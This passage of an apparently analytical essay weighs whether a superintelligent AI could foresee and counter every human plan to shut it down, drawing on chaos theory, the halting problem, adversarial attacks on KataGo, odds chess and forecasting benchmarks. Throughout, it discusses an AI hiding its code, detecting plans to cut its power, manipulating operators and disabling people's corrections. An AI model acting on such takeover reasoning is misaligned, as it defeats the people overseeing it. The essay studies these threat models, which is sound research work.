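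Reflexivity requires opponents to notice what the system is doing and have time to respond. Trivedi and colleagues compare the problem to a repeated game against an adversary who observes your strategy and chooses the best reply. This comparison would not apply to an AI that prepared in secret and struck once. They also observe that developers can update AI systems in days, while organisations may take months to change, which favours the AI if the conflict is short.

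An AI with a general counter that works against many plans doesn't have to predict the joint behaviour of everyone on Earth, just as someone who blocks the only bridge into a town doesn't have to know who was planning to cross it. Combinatorial explosion becomes a serious difficulty when the AI has no such counter and has to prepare separately for many different groups.

The argument also depends on how the developers train the system. An AI that had practised for years against opponents who learned from its moves would not be solipsistic in Trivedi and colleagues' sense, though it could still misjudge how people would react.

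### Ismail's impossibility theorem

The economist Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, makes the boldest claim, a proof that superhuman AI can't exist under certain conditions. He considers two-player games in which both players see every move. A superhuman AI, in his definition, does better than a representative human in at least one such game and never does worse in any. Its play must also never be below average in the judgment of human experts. He makes three assumptions:

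1. *Access*: the human can read and copy the AI's source code, and so knows its strategy.
2. *Rationality*: the human always chooses the best response to that strategy.
3. *Freedom of the mind*: the AI can't copy the human's brain or otherwise predict the human's choices.

The proof uses the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. Continuing makes the total prize grow, but whoever stops gets the larger share. The player with the last move would do best to stop, so the other player should stop one move earlier, and so on back to the start. By this reasoning, called backward induction, the first player should stop at once. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue at first and earn much more than they would by stopping at once.

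This leaves the AI with two bad options. If it stops at the first move more than 75% of the time, it earns less than ordinary people do. If it continues more often, the human who has read its code can choose the most profitable moment to stop. The AI can't predict when that will be, so the human earns more than the AI, and the AI isn't superhuman by Ismail's definition.

A proponent would reject the assumption that people could read the AI's current code, because an AI in conflict with them would try to prevent it. Ismail agrees that without access the human might misjudge the AI's strategy and lose. Even with the code, a person would need to work out what a vast program was about to do, and Lewis and Richardson doubted that both sides could finish that kind of calculation. Ismail recommends making AI research widely accessible, but published research would not guarantee access to a system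 that had since rewritten itself.

Premise 3 is that the AI can foresee people's plans, so a proponent who accepts it would also reject freedom of the mind. Ismail assumes that the AI can't predict a person's choices, so his theorem is no evidence against premise 3.

Another problem with applying the theorem to a fight for control is that both players in the centipede game can gain by continuing. In a zero-sum game, the minimax theorem protects a player even when the opponent has read their strategy. If the AI's code made it flip a fair coin in matching pennies, a person who read the code would still win only half the time. Across a series of zero-sum games in which the players swapped roles, an AI using the best mixed strategy would never do worse on average than its human opponent. But the AI would have to find that strategy, which may be beyond any computer in a game as large as chess.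 If it failed, someone with its code and enough computing power could search for situations in which it makes mistakes.

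## Limits on prediction from physics and computation

People can use dice and secrecy to make a plan hard to predict, but some things are unpredictable without any such effort. Physics limits how far ahead anyone can forecast certain systems, and mathematics limits which questions any computer can answer. A superintelligence would face both limits, but it may not need the forecasts they rule out.

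### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates the physical limit on prediction for a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls that approach the same disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at points that differ by a small angle, which is at least d/R. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so their directions now differ by twice that amount, or at least 2d/R. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

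L × 2d/R = (2L/R) × d = 5d

An error in the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error of 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, has grown by a factor of at least 5^12, or about 244 million, and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk could miss it completely. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces.

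The number 12 depends on how precisely the player knows the starting position, but only weakly. If errors grow by a factor g at each step, and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size E, the forecast lasts for

N = log(E/d) / log(g)

steps. The starting error d appears only inside a logarithm. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds log(1000)/log(5), or about 4.3 bounces, however good the measurement was before:

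| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6.3 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 10.6 |
| 1 billionth of a millimetre | 14.9 |

Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best possible precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more definite position means a less definite velocity. This is too pessimistic for something as heavy as a pinball. A rough calculation for an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second puts the quantum limit near 10^−17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But this correction only raises the number of predictable bounces from 12 to about 22.

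Physicists call a system *chaotic* if small errors grow exponentially. Chaotic systems differ greatly in how soon they become unpredictable. The usual measure is the *Lyapunov time*, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that it is typically less than a second for chaos among neurons, but probably at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle. Chaos in the mantle would therefore not prevent forecasts on a human timescale.

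### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The atmosphere is the best-known chaotic system. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. A later study found that cutting the errors in today's starting data tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Experiments with idealised models give limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them, and averaging many forecasts may extend the limit to about 23 days.

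Working forecasts have not passed this range by much. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs medium-range forecasts up to 15 days ahead and forecasts average conditions beyond that, according to its *About our forecasts*. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports signs of improvement at two weeks but less in weeks three and four, which it calls "a very challenging forecasting timescale".

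More precise measurements may help even less with the weather than with pinball. Small eddies in the air change faster than large storms, so smaller errors also grow faster. If the first improvement in precision added four days to a forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before, all the improvements together would add less than eight days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this faster growth of smaller errors the "real" butterfly effect and notes that researchers still debate how much it matters in practice.

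They also found that AI weather models lack this effect and forecast better without it. The data used to train these models leave out small, fast motions of the air. The models therefore learn how such motions usually affect large weather systems, without tracking each one and accumulating its errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of a model called Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. The hourly version behaved more like the real atmosphere when they introduced tiny errors, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Four newer models also reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors poorly, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026). A superintelligence might likewise predict some things better by ignoring most of the detail.

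Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. However, they needed to know the outcome to choose those conditions, and it is an open question whether anyone could find them in time for a real forecast. The same conditions reduced errors by at most 21% in a second model, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws. A superintelligence might add days or even weeks to today's forecasts, but nothing in this research suggests that it could predict the date of a storm a year ahead.

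### Questions that no program can answer

Chaos prevents prediction when information is incomplete, but there are also questions that no computer can answer even with complete information. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The problem is to find a method that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

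No such method exists, and the proof is short. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops at once if it is no.

When D receives its own text as input, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and it stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so H cannot exist.

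D does the opposite of what H predicts, much as Scriven's contrary agent did with its predictor. Lewis and Richardson objected that the agent might not have enough computing power to work out the prediction. That objection doesn't apply to D, because it contains a copy of H and has unlimited time to run it.

The theorem rules out a single program that can correctly tell whether any given program will stop, but it doesn't make any particular program unpredictable. A program that prints one word and then ends will obviously stop, and engineers often prove the same about much longer programs. Running a program for a million steps also shows whether it stops within a million steps. Most plans against an AI would have a deadline, so the AI would usually face this easier, time-limited question.

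An AI could also protect itself from a program without predicting what the program will do. An operating system can close a frozen application without determining whether it would ever have finished. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a guarantee about a program before running it, including people who want to prove that an AI is safe.

A related idea is *computational irreducibility*, a term introduced by the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Some processes have shortcuts, as in the stone game, where dividing the size of the pile by three shows who will win. A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that learning its state after a million steps takes about a million steps of calculation. Wolfram's standard examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell repeatedly changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours.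 He argues that some of these simple rules produce patterns that nobody can calculate faster than by following the rule.

Irreducibility makes prediction slow but not impossible. A computer that simulates a process 24 times as fast as it happens can predict a full day of it in one hour, provided that it has the exact rule and starting state. A superintelligence with fast computers could therefore predict the outcome of a slow irreducible process in advance, but it would have no such lead over a rival AI running on equally fast computers.

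### Google DeepMind's list of limits

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, set out the main theoretical limits on superintelligence. They set a high bar for the term. Their superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had spent ten years on a single problem, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They nevertheless write that it would be "neither all-knowing nor all-powerful", for six kinds of reason:

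| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Information can't travel faster than light. Erasing it takes a minimum amount of energy, and a given amount of space and energy can hold only so much of it. |
| Real time | Experiments on weather, living things, economies and societies take as long as they take, unless someone can simulate them precisely enough. |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy. Making the others takes time and resources. |
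| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements limit both prediction and control. |
| Complexity | Some problems take too many steps to solve exactly, although approximate solutions often work well. |
| Logic | The halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what anyone can compute or prove. |

Genewein and colleagues caution that this list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could do any specific thing, such as cure ageing. They add that the limits "may leave quite some slack compared to practical limits", so practical obstacles may stop real systems long before they reach the theoretical limits.

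Bremermann's limit, a physical limit on the speed of computation, is about 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter. AI Impacts cites an informal poll in which most neuroscientists thought that simulating a human brain would take between 10^18 and 10^25 operations per second. A computer could therefore be trillions of times as powerful as a brain and still be far below this limit.

The limits from complexity are less certain than the others because many of them rest on unproved conjectures that certain problems have no fast solution. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. A superintelligence might overturn other conjectures in the same way,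 but not the halting theorem, which has been proved.

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a perfectly intelligent agent. No computer could run it exactly, but it serves as an upper bound on machine intelligence. AIXI does better than any other agent on average across all the environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. It doesn't do best in every environment, because it has to learn which one it is in and can make mistakes while learning. So even an agent with the maximum possible intelligence, by this definition, would not have a winning response to every situation.

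### Whether limited foresight narrows the gap

Greater intelligence brings little advantage in predicting things that nobody can predict. In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) objects that any real intellect has only approximate measurements, and that chaos makes these useless for prediction after a while.

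They argue that a superintelligence can have little advantage over people at a task either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well, like predicting where a pinball will be after 12 bounces. They accept that a superintelligence could do far better than people at many tasks in between. It could also predict the overall statistics of many chaotic systems, much as a climate scientist can say that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day. But sometimes the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

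Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would stop matching the chaotic parts of the original's activity within about a second. AI Impacts illustrates the point with a story about an AI confined to a computer. The AI says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, and a long chain of events ends with factories building deadly nanotechnology. AI Impacts calls this kind of plan "ridiculous" because chaos would make at least one of the predictions it requires impossible.

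This is a good argument against plans that depend on long chains of exact predictions, but it applies much less to ordinary manipulation. AI Impacts acknowledges that many things people do are predictable, partly because not everything in the brain is chaotic. Fraudsters regularly deceive strangers without a detailed model of their brains. They use stories that work on many people and change the story if the victim becomes suspicious.

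In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will become far better than people at many kinds of work. But they expect its advantage to shrink as plans get longer, because large systems with many people in them become unpredictable, and simple rules of thumb then do about as well as sophisticated analysis. They think an AI engineer would be much more valuable than an AI chief executive.

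Barak and Edelman also think that most discussions wrongly compare a hostile AI with unaided people. People would have their own AI systems for short-term tasks such as writing software, finding security flaws and checking other systems. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If long-term planning brings little extra benefit, the second company might have no decisive advantage.

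Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. They infer that jobs with longer planning horizons depend less on the kind of intelligence these tests measure.

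The same figures contain some evidence against this view. Chief executives of the smallest companies in the data scored about 0.4 above average, those of medium-sized ones 0.6 and those of the largest 0.85, so higher scores went with greater responsibility. AI Impacts suggests that the gap between executives and doctors may instead exist because companies give up some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma. The data cover only the human range, so they can't show what a much greater intelligence could do.

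AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have a valid point but doubts that people with narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Intelligence still helps in chaotic situations, because good rules of thumb are hard to find. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects instead that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people can't match, and that showing most elaborate strategies fail would not rule this out.

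### Control without long forecasts

People can often control things they can't predict, and this is the most important reply to these arguments. Heninger himself points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp, and avoid the chaotic part of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics take this as a refutation, because people can achieve enormous scores without predicting 12 bounces. One of them adds that someone who needed a high score could use a magnet, or open the machine and reprogram it.

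Engineers use *feedback control*, which means repeatedly measuring what a system is doing and correcting it. Suppose a player could correct the ball's position in Heninger's machine to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction, and the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely. If the player corrected it only after every fourth bounce, the error would grow to more than 6 cm and the player would lose control of the ball. A player who corrects the ball after every bounce never has to forecast more than one bounce ahead.

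The same discussion cites fusion reactors, whose hot plasma is highly chaotic and would escape in milliseconds without constant correction by control systems that are fast but not especially intelligent. Speed can also replace prediction in a contest with a person. In one demonstration, a robot wins at rock-paper-scissors because its high-speed camera detects the shape the person's hand is forming and its own hand responds in time. Even a player who chose by rolling a die would lose, because choosing at random helps only until the choice becomes visible.

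*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes a broader objection to the argument from chaos. If chaos made ambitious plans impossible, people could not have carried out theirs. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, critics would need to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which is hard to believe when science is still finding new ones. Critics would also have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic parts of a problem. An AI that knew a step was unpredictable could choose a plan without it.

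AI Impacts notes, however, that controlling the weather would take daily adjustments, because new errors keep growing. An AI that relied on feedback would therefore need sensors, ways to act, and a connection that people had not cut. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that the people or machines an AI is trying to influence can use feedback too. If they notice a small push and correct for it quickly, they can cancel its effect with much less intelligence than the AI used to plan it. The AI would then have to keep pushing or disable whatever was correcting for it.

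People face the same limits as the AI. A government planning an attack on a data centre can't predict the weather a month ahead or know how every official will react. But unpredictability hurts the AI more if it has to survive repeated attempts and its opponents need to succeed only once, as in the example of the three guards.

### Which claim the limits affect

Chaos refutes the strong claim if countering a plan requires predicting exactly what opponents will do. Opponents could pick a plan with a lottery machine, and no intellect could calculate the result far in advance. But an AI would not need to predict the choice if it had a strategy that won against every plan. Chaos would then be a problem only if that strategy depended on something chaotic, such as clear weather on a particular day or the exact reaction of one frightened person.

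The halting theorem rules out a general method for predicting what every hostile program would eventually do. An AI could avoid the problem by refusing to run any unfamiliar software, but it would then lose software it might need. The claim that a superintelligence could anticipate and counter every plan against it requires a defence that avoids such trade-offs or works despite all of them.

These limits affect the weaker claim much less. The plans people would probably attempt, such as cutting off electricity, seizing computers or passing emergency laws, take many people days or weeks to prepare. An AI could detect the preparations without predicting anyone's exact thoughts, and could respond as events developed. Barak and Edelman's argument gives some reason to doubt the weaker claim in a conflict that lasts years, especially if people have capable AI systems on their side, but much less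 in a short one.

Of the limits that Genewein and colleagues list, the two about time and materials count most against the weaker claim. They apply even when the AI has predicted a plan perfectly. If the AI learns on Monday that people will cut its power on Friday, and new generators take two weeks to arrive, the power cut will still work.

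## How superhuman systems fare against adversaries

No superintelligence exists to test, but computer programs already beat every human player at several games, and people have spent years looking for ways to beat them. The best public Go program had a weakness that a person could learn to exploit. Chess programs, however, can start a game without one of their rooks and still beat strong players.

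### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. These attackers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, which couldn't learn from its losses, and they could look up how its neural network would respond to any position.

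The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They blocked this tactic with a simple rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. This attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

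The attack worked even when KataGo searched deeply before each move. At 4,096 search steps per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any person, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million steps, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

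The attacker otherwise plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, whereas KataGo beats professionals. A program can therefore win almost every ordinary game and still fail to counter a strange plan from a much weaker player.

People can use the same plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. With that head start, a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo and four other strong programs.

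But nobody seems to have found the flaw by playing. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the flaw. This fits the weaker claim, that a superintelligence could defeat the plans people would actually attempt, if those people have no AI systems of their own to search for flaws.

### Repairs that hold only against known attacks

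KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was the developers' own method, after another year of training. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo was trained to beat the latest attacker and the attacker was then trained to beat the new KataGo. The third was a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. Newly trained attackers beat all three. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues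 and with figures from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
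| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the higher figure for May 2024 doesn't mean KataGo had become easier to beat. More search helped KataGo in every comparison the table allows. It helped most against another attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained after the arms race, which won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search but only 4% when it used 4,096.

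By the end of the arms race, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, but it still had no counter to the next new attack. KataGo's developer points out in a discussion of *Beyond the Board* that most of the new attacks were still variations on the ring. A person who understands the danger can handle all of these variations about equally well, whereas KataGo seems to have learned them one at a time. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and lets the attacker revive a group that had seemed lost. The attacker that exploits this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps.

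Because the transformer had the same flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself gets little practice against plans that no copy would try. If that is the cause, a superintelligence that prepared for conflict by simulating opponents like itself could have similar gaps.

A proponent can object that these experiments were unusually favourable to the attacker. KataGo couldn't learn during a match and, unlike a novice, it couldn't understand an explanation of its mistakes. A superintelligence would notice that it kept losing rings of stones, or read the research, and change how it played. It would also try to stop its enemies from practising on a copy of it. Practice mattered a great deal, because when Wang and colleagues used the attacker they had trained against KataGo on two programs it hadn't trained against, it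 won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

Given this objection, a superintelligence would probably soon fix any particular flaw. In the arms race, learning to resist an attack took about one-eighteenth as much computing as developing one. But an AI can make such a repair only if it survives the attack that exposes the flaw. KataGo can play again after any number of losses, but an AI that people have switched off might get no second chance. The strong claim requires the system to have a counter before it sees the attack, and none of these defences provided that.

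There appears to be no published attack of this kind on the networks that KataGo has released since May 2024, so it is unclear whether the weakness persists. In the most prominent recent challenge to KataGo, a match in July 2026, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo used ordinary good play instead. He started each game with two extra stones, lost the first game and won the next two. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) attributes his win to collecting territory and avoiding fights.

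Shin also had much more time. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game. It values the two stones at about 17 points. Shin won the second game by four and a half points and the third by eleven and a half, so KataGo made up only part of the deficit. A person with a large enough lead can beat a stronger opponent by keeping the position simple.

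### Chess without a rook

Chess gives more impressive evidence that skill can make up for a material disadvantage, which chess players call "odds". Volunteers have adapted the program Leela Chess Zero to play at odds against people.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela played without one of its rooks. The human players ranged from strong club players to an international master, the rank below grandmaster. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move and could win prize money. Leela moved quickly on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

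A player who starts a rook down will almost certainly lose against perfect play. Leela therefore began these games with no counter to its opponents' best plan, but it usually won because they didn't find that plan. It kept positions complicated until people overlooked something. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some people who scored above 90% still lost. These results support the weaker claim, but not the claim that a superintelligence could counter every plan.

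The organisers estimate that people play about 600 rating points better against Leela at the slow pace of the Jerusalem event than in "blitz" games, where each side has a few minutes. That is about the difference between a good club player and a grandmaster. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

A knight is a smaller handicap than a rook, and the results at knight odds show the same effect. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, lost six of ten blitz games and drew the rest, but won one and drew three of four games at other speeds. Joel Benjamin, an older grandmaster,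 then narrowly won a match of slow games, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

Extra time isn't always enough for a human to beat a chess program that starts a knight down. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman won only 2 of 18 such games against the program and lost 14, with 15 minutes per side plus ten seconds per move. That version of the program used a network trained specially for knight odds, so preparing for a particular disadvantage can reduce its effect.

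At larger odds, the best human players come out ahead. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Jeffery Xiong was the only player to beat it over a series of blitz games, by 20 to 14, while several other grandmasters failed. Skill can't make up for every disadvantage, since a player with only a king can never win. An AI in conflict with people might face a disadvantage it could overcome or one it couldn't, depending on what equipment it controls. Its intelligence would matter most if people had to respond quickly.

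### Games with hidden information

Poker and the board game Stratego hide some information from the players, unlike chess and Go. In Texas hold'em, a form of poker, each player has two hidden cards, so there are 1,326 possible hands. The program Libratus beat top professionals at the two-player version in work published in 2018. Its method involved reasoning about every hand a player might hold, which is practical only when there are few possibilities.

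In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. The program DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best human players were still stronger.

That changed with Ataraxos, a program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos learns from games against itself to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, it generates many arrangements of those pieces that fit the game so far, plays out its possible moves under each, and shifts towards the moves that do best on average. Training cost only a few thousand dollars.

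The Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

These results are good evidence that secrecy alone doesn't protect a weaker player. But both sides in Stratego start equally ignorant, so the results don't show that skill can overcome the disadvantage an AI would have if people knew its weaknesses and it didn't know their plans. Niemeijer's freedom to adapt came closest to putting the AI at such a disadvantage, but 20 games gave him far less opportunity to find a flaw than KataGo's attackers had.

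A program that wins a long match can still lose many of its games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report results for their program that plays Generals.io, a war game in which players can't see the whole map. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The second opponent won 36% of the games, and at that rate would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.64^5) of winning at least once in five independent attempts. Niemeijer won one game in 20 against Ataraxos, which would give him about a 23% chance.

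Some of these losses are unavoidable, because playing well with hidden information requires randomising, and a randomised strategy guarantees only an average result. Superhuman skill at such games is therefore a poor defence if a single loss is fatal, unless the stronger side can also prevent further attempts.

### Forecasting real events

All these games have fixed rules, and a program can practise them millions of times. Real plans depend on politics, money and personalities. Researchers test how well AI systems can predict such things by asking them to forecast events. They usually grade the forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers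 50% scores 0.25.

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Its questions cover subjects such as politics and finance, and some come from prediction markets. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in the early results, where lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best AI models of 2024 scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts for market questions and 0.136 when they could not.

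By November 2025, an AI system built for forecasting was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on three sets of ForecastBench questions, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025). The system searches for relevant information before it answers. The superforecasters scored between 0.074 and 0.115, and the best earlier AI system between 0.107 and 0.145 (lower is better). However, the paper describes ForecastBench as relatively easy.

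General-purpose models without such support have done worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which leading models were consistently overconfident and mostly did worse than a forecast based only on how often such events happen. Overconfidence is a serious weakness in a system that has to identify plans it might have missed. KataGo's estimates of 99% show the same problem. Models released since that test may do better.

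*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection, based on ForecastBench scores, that AI models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. It leaves open whether the models would be as accurate on vaguer questions about the distant future. The scores therefore don't establish whether an AI's lead over people would shrink for longer-range forecasts.

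Even perfect scores on such tests would not fully prove premise 3, on foresight. Someone has already written the question, so the forecaster only has to estimate how likely the event is. An AI watching for hostile plans would first have to think of the plan. The people behind a forecasting question are also rarely trying to mislead the forecaster.

### How much better forecasting could become

Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that AI could improve greatly on human forecasting. He starts from research finding that experts become good by building detailed mental models of their subject and correcting their errors. This requires a subject with stable patterns and clear, rapid feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both. Intelligence analysts, who often never learn whether they were right, perform much less well.

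Even professional intelligence analysts' forecasts can be improved on. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs beat analysts who had access to classified data. These amateurs were also more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. Better forecasters can therefore see further ahead, at least over several months. But an earlier study of long-term political forecasts found that experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

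Sotala sees two main ways AI could do better than people. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they can usually keep track of only about three causes, whereas a computer could follow thousands. An AI could also investigate many parts of a question at once and combine the answers. In the tournament, teams that shared information did better than equally trained people working alone, even though they had to share it by reading and writing.

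A professor's forecast for Poland shows both the power and the limits of a small model. He used three factors, inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, to predict how the economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. Most of the forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than expected because the government was reluctant to close unproductive factories. A larger model might have included this reluctance, but the professor could also have added it to the small one after the first surprise.

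An AI would need feedback to build such models of people, and Sotala suggests that it could get much of this from recorded conversations, videos and research papers without running its own experiments. That is plausible for everyday behaviour but less so for governments' responses to a hostile superintelligence, of which there are no records. Unusual events might still have predictable consequences. Sotala cites the argument that forecasters who could not have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001 could have predicted much of what followed, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

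Sotala rejects the strong claim and defends something close to the weaker one. He argues that a single plan that takes every possibility into account is "surely impossible", but that an AI could adapt to surprises faster and better than its opponents, as expert game players do. Leela's victories without a rook are a good example. He leaves aside how far people could use narrower AI systems to detect and resist such an AI, and the attacks on KataGo suggest this could matter a lot.

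### What would test the strong claim

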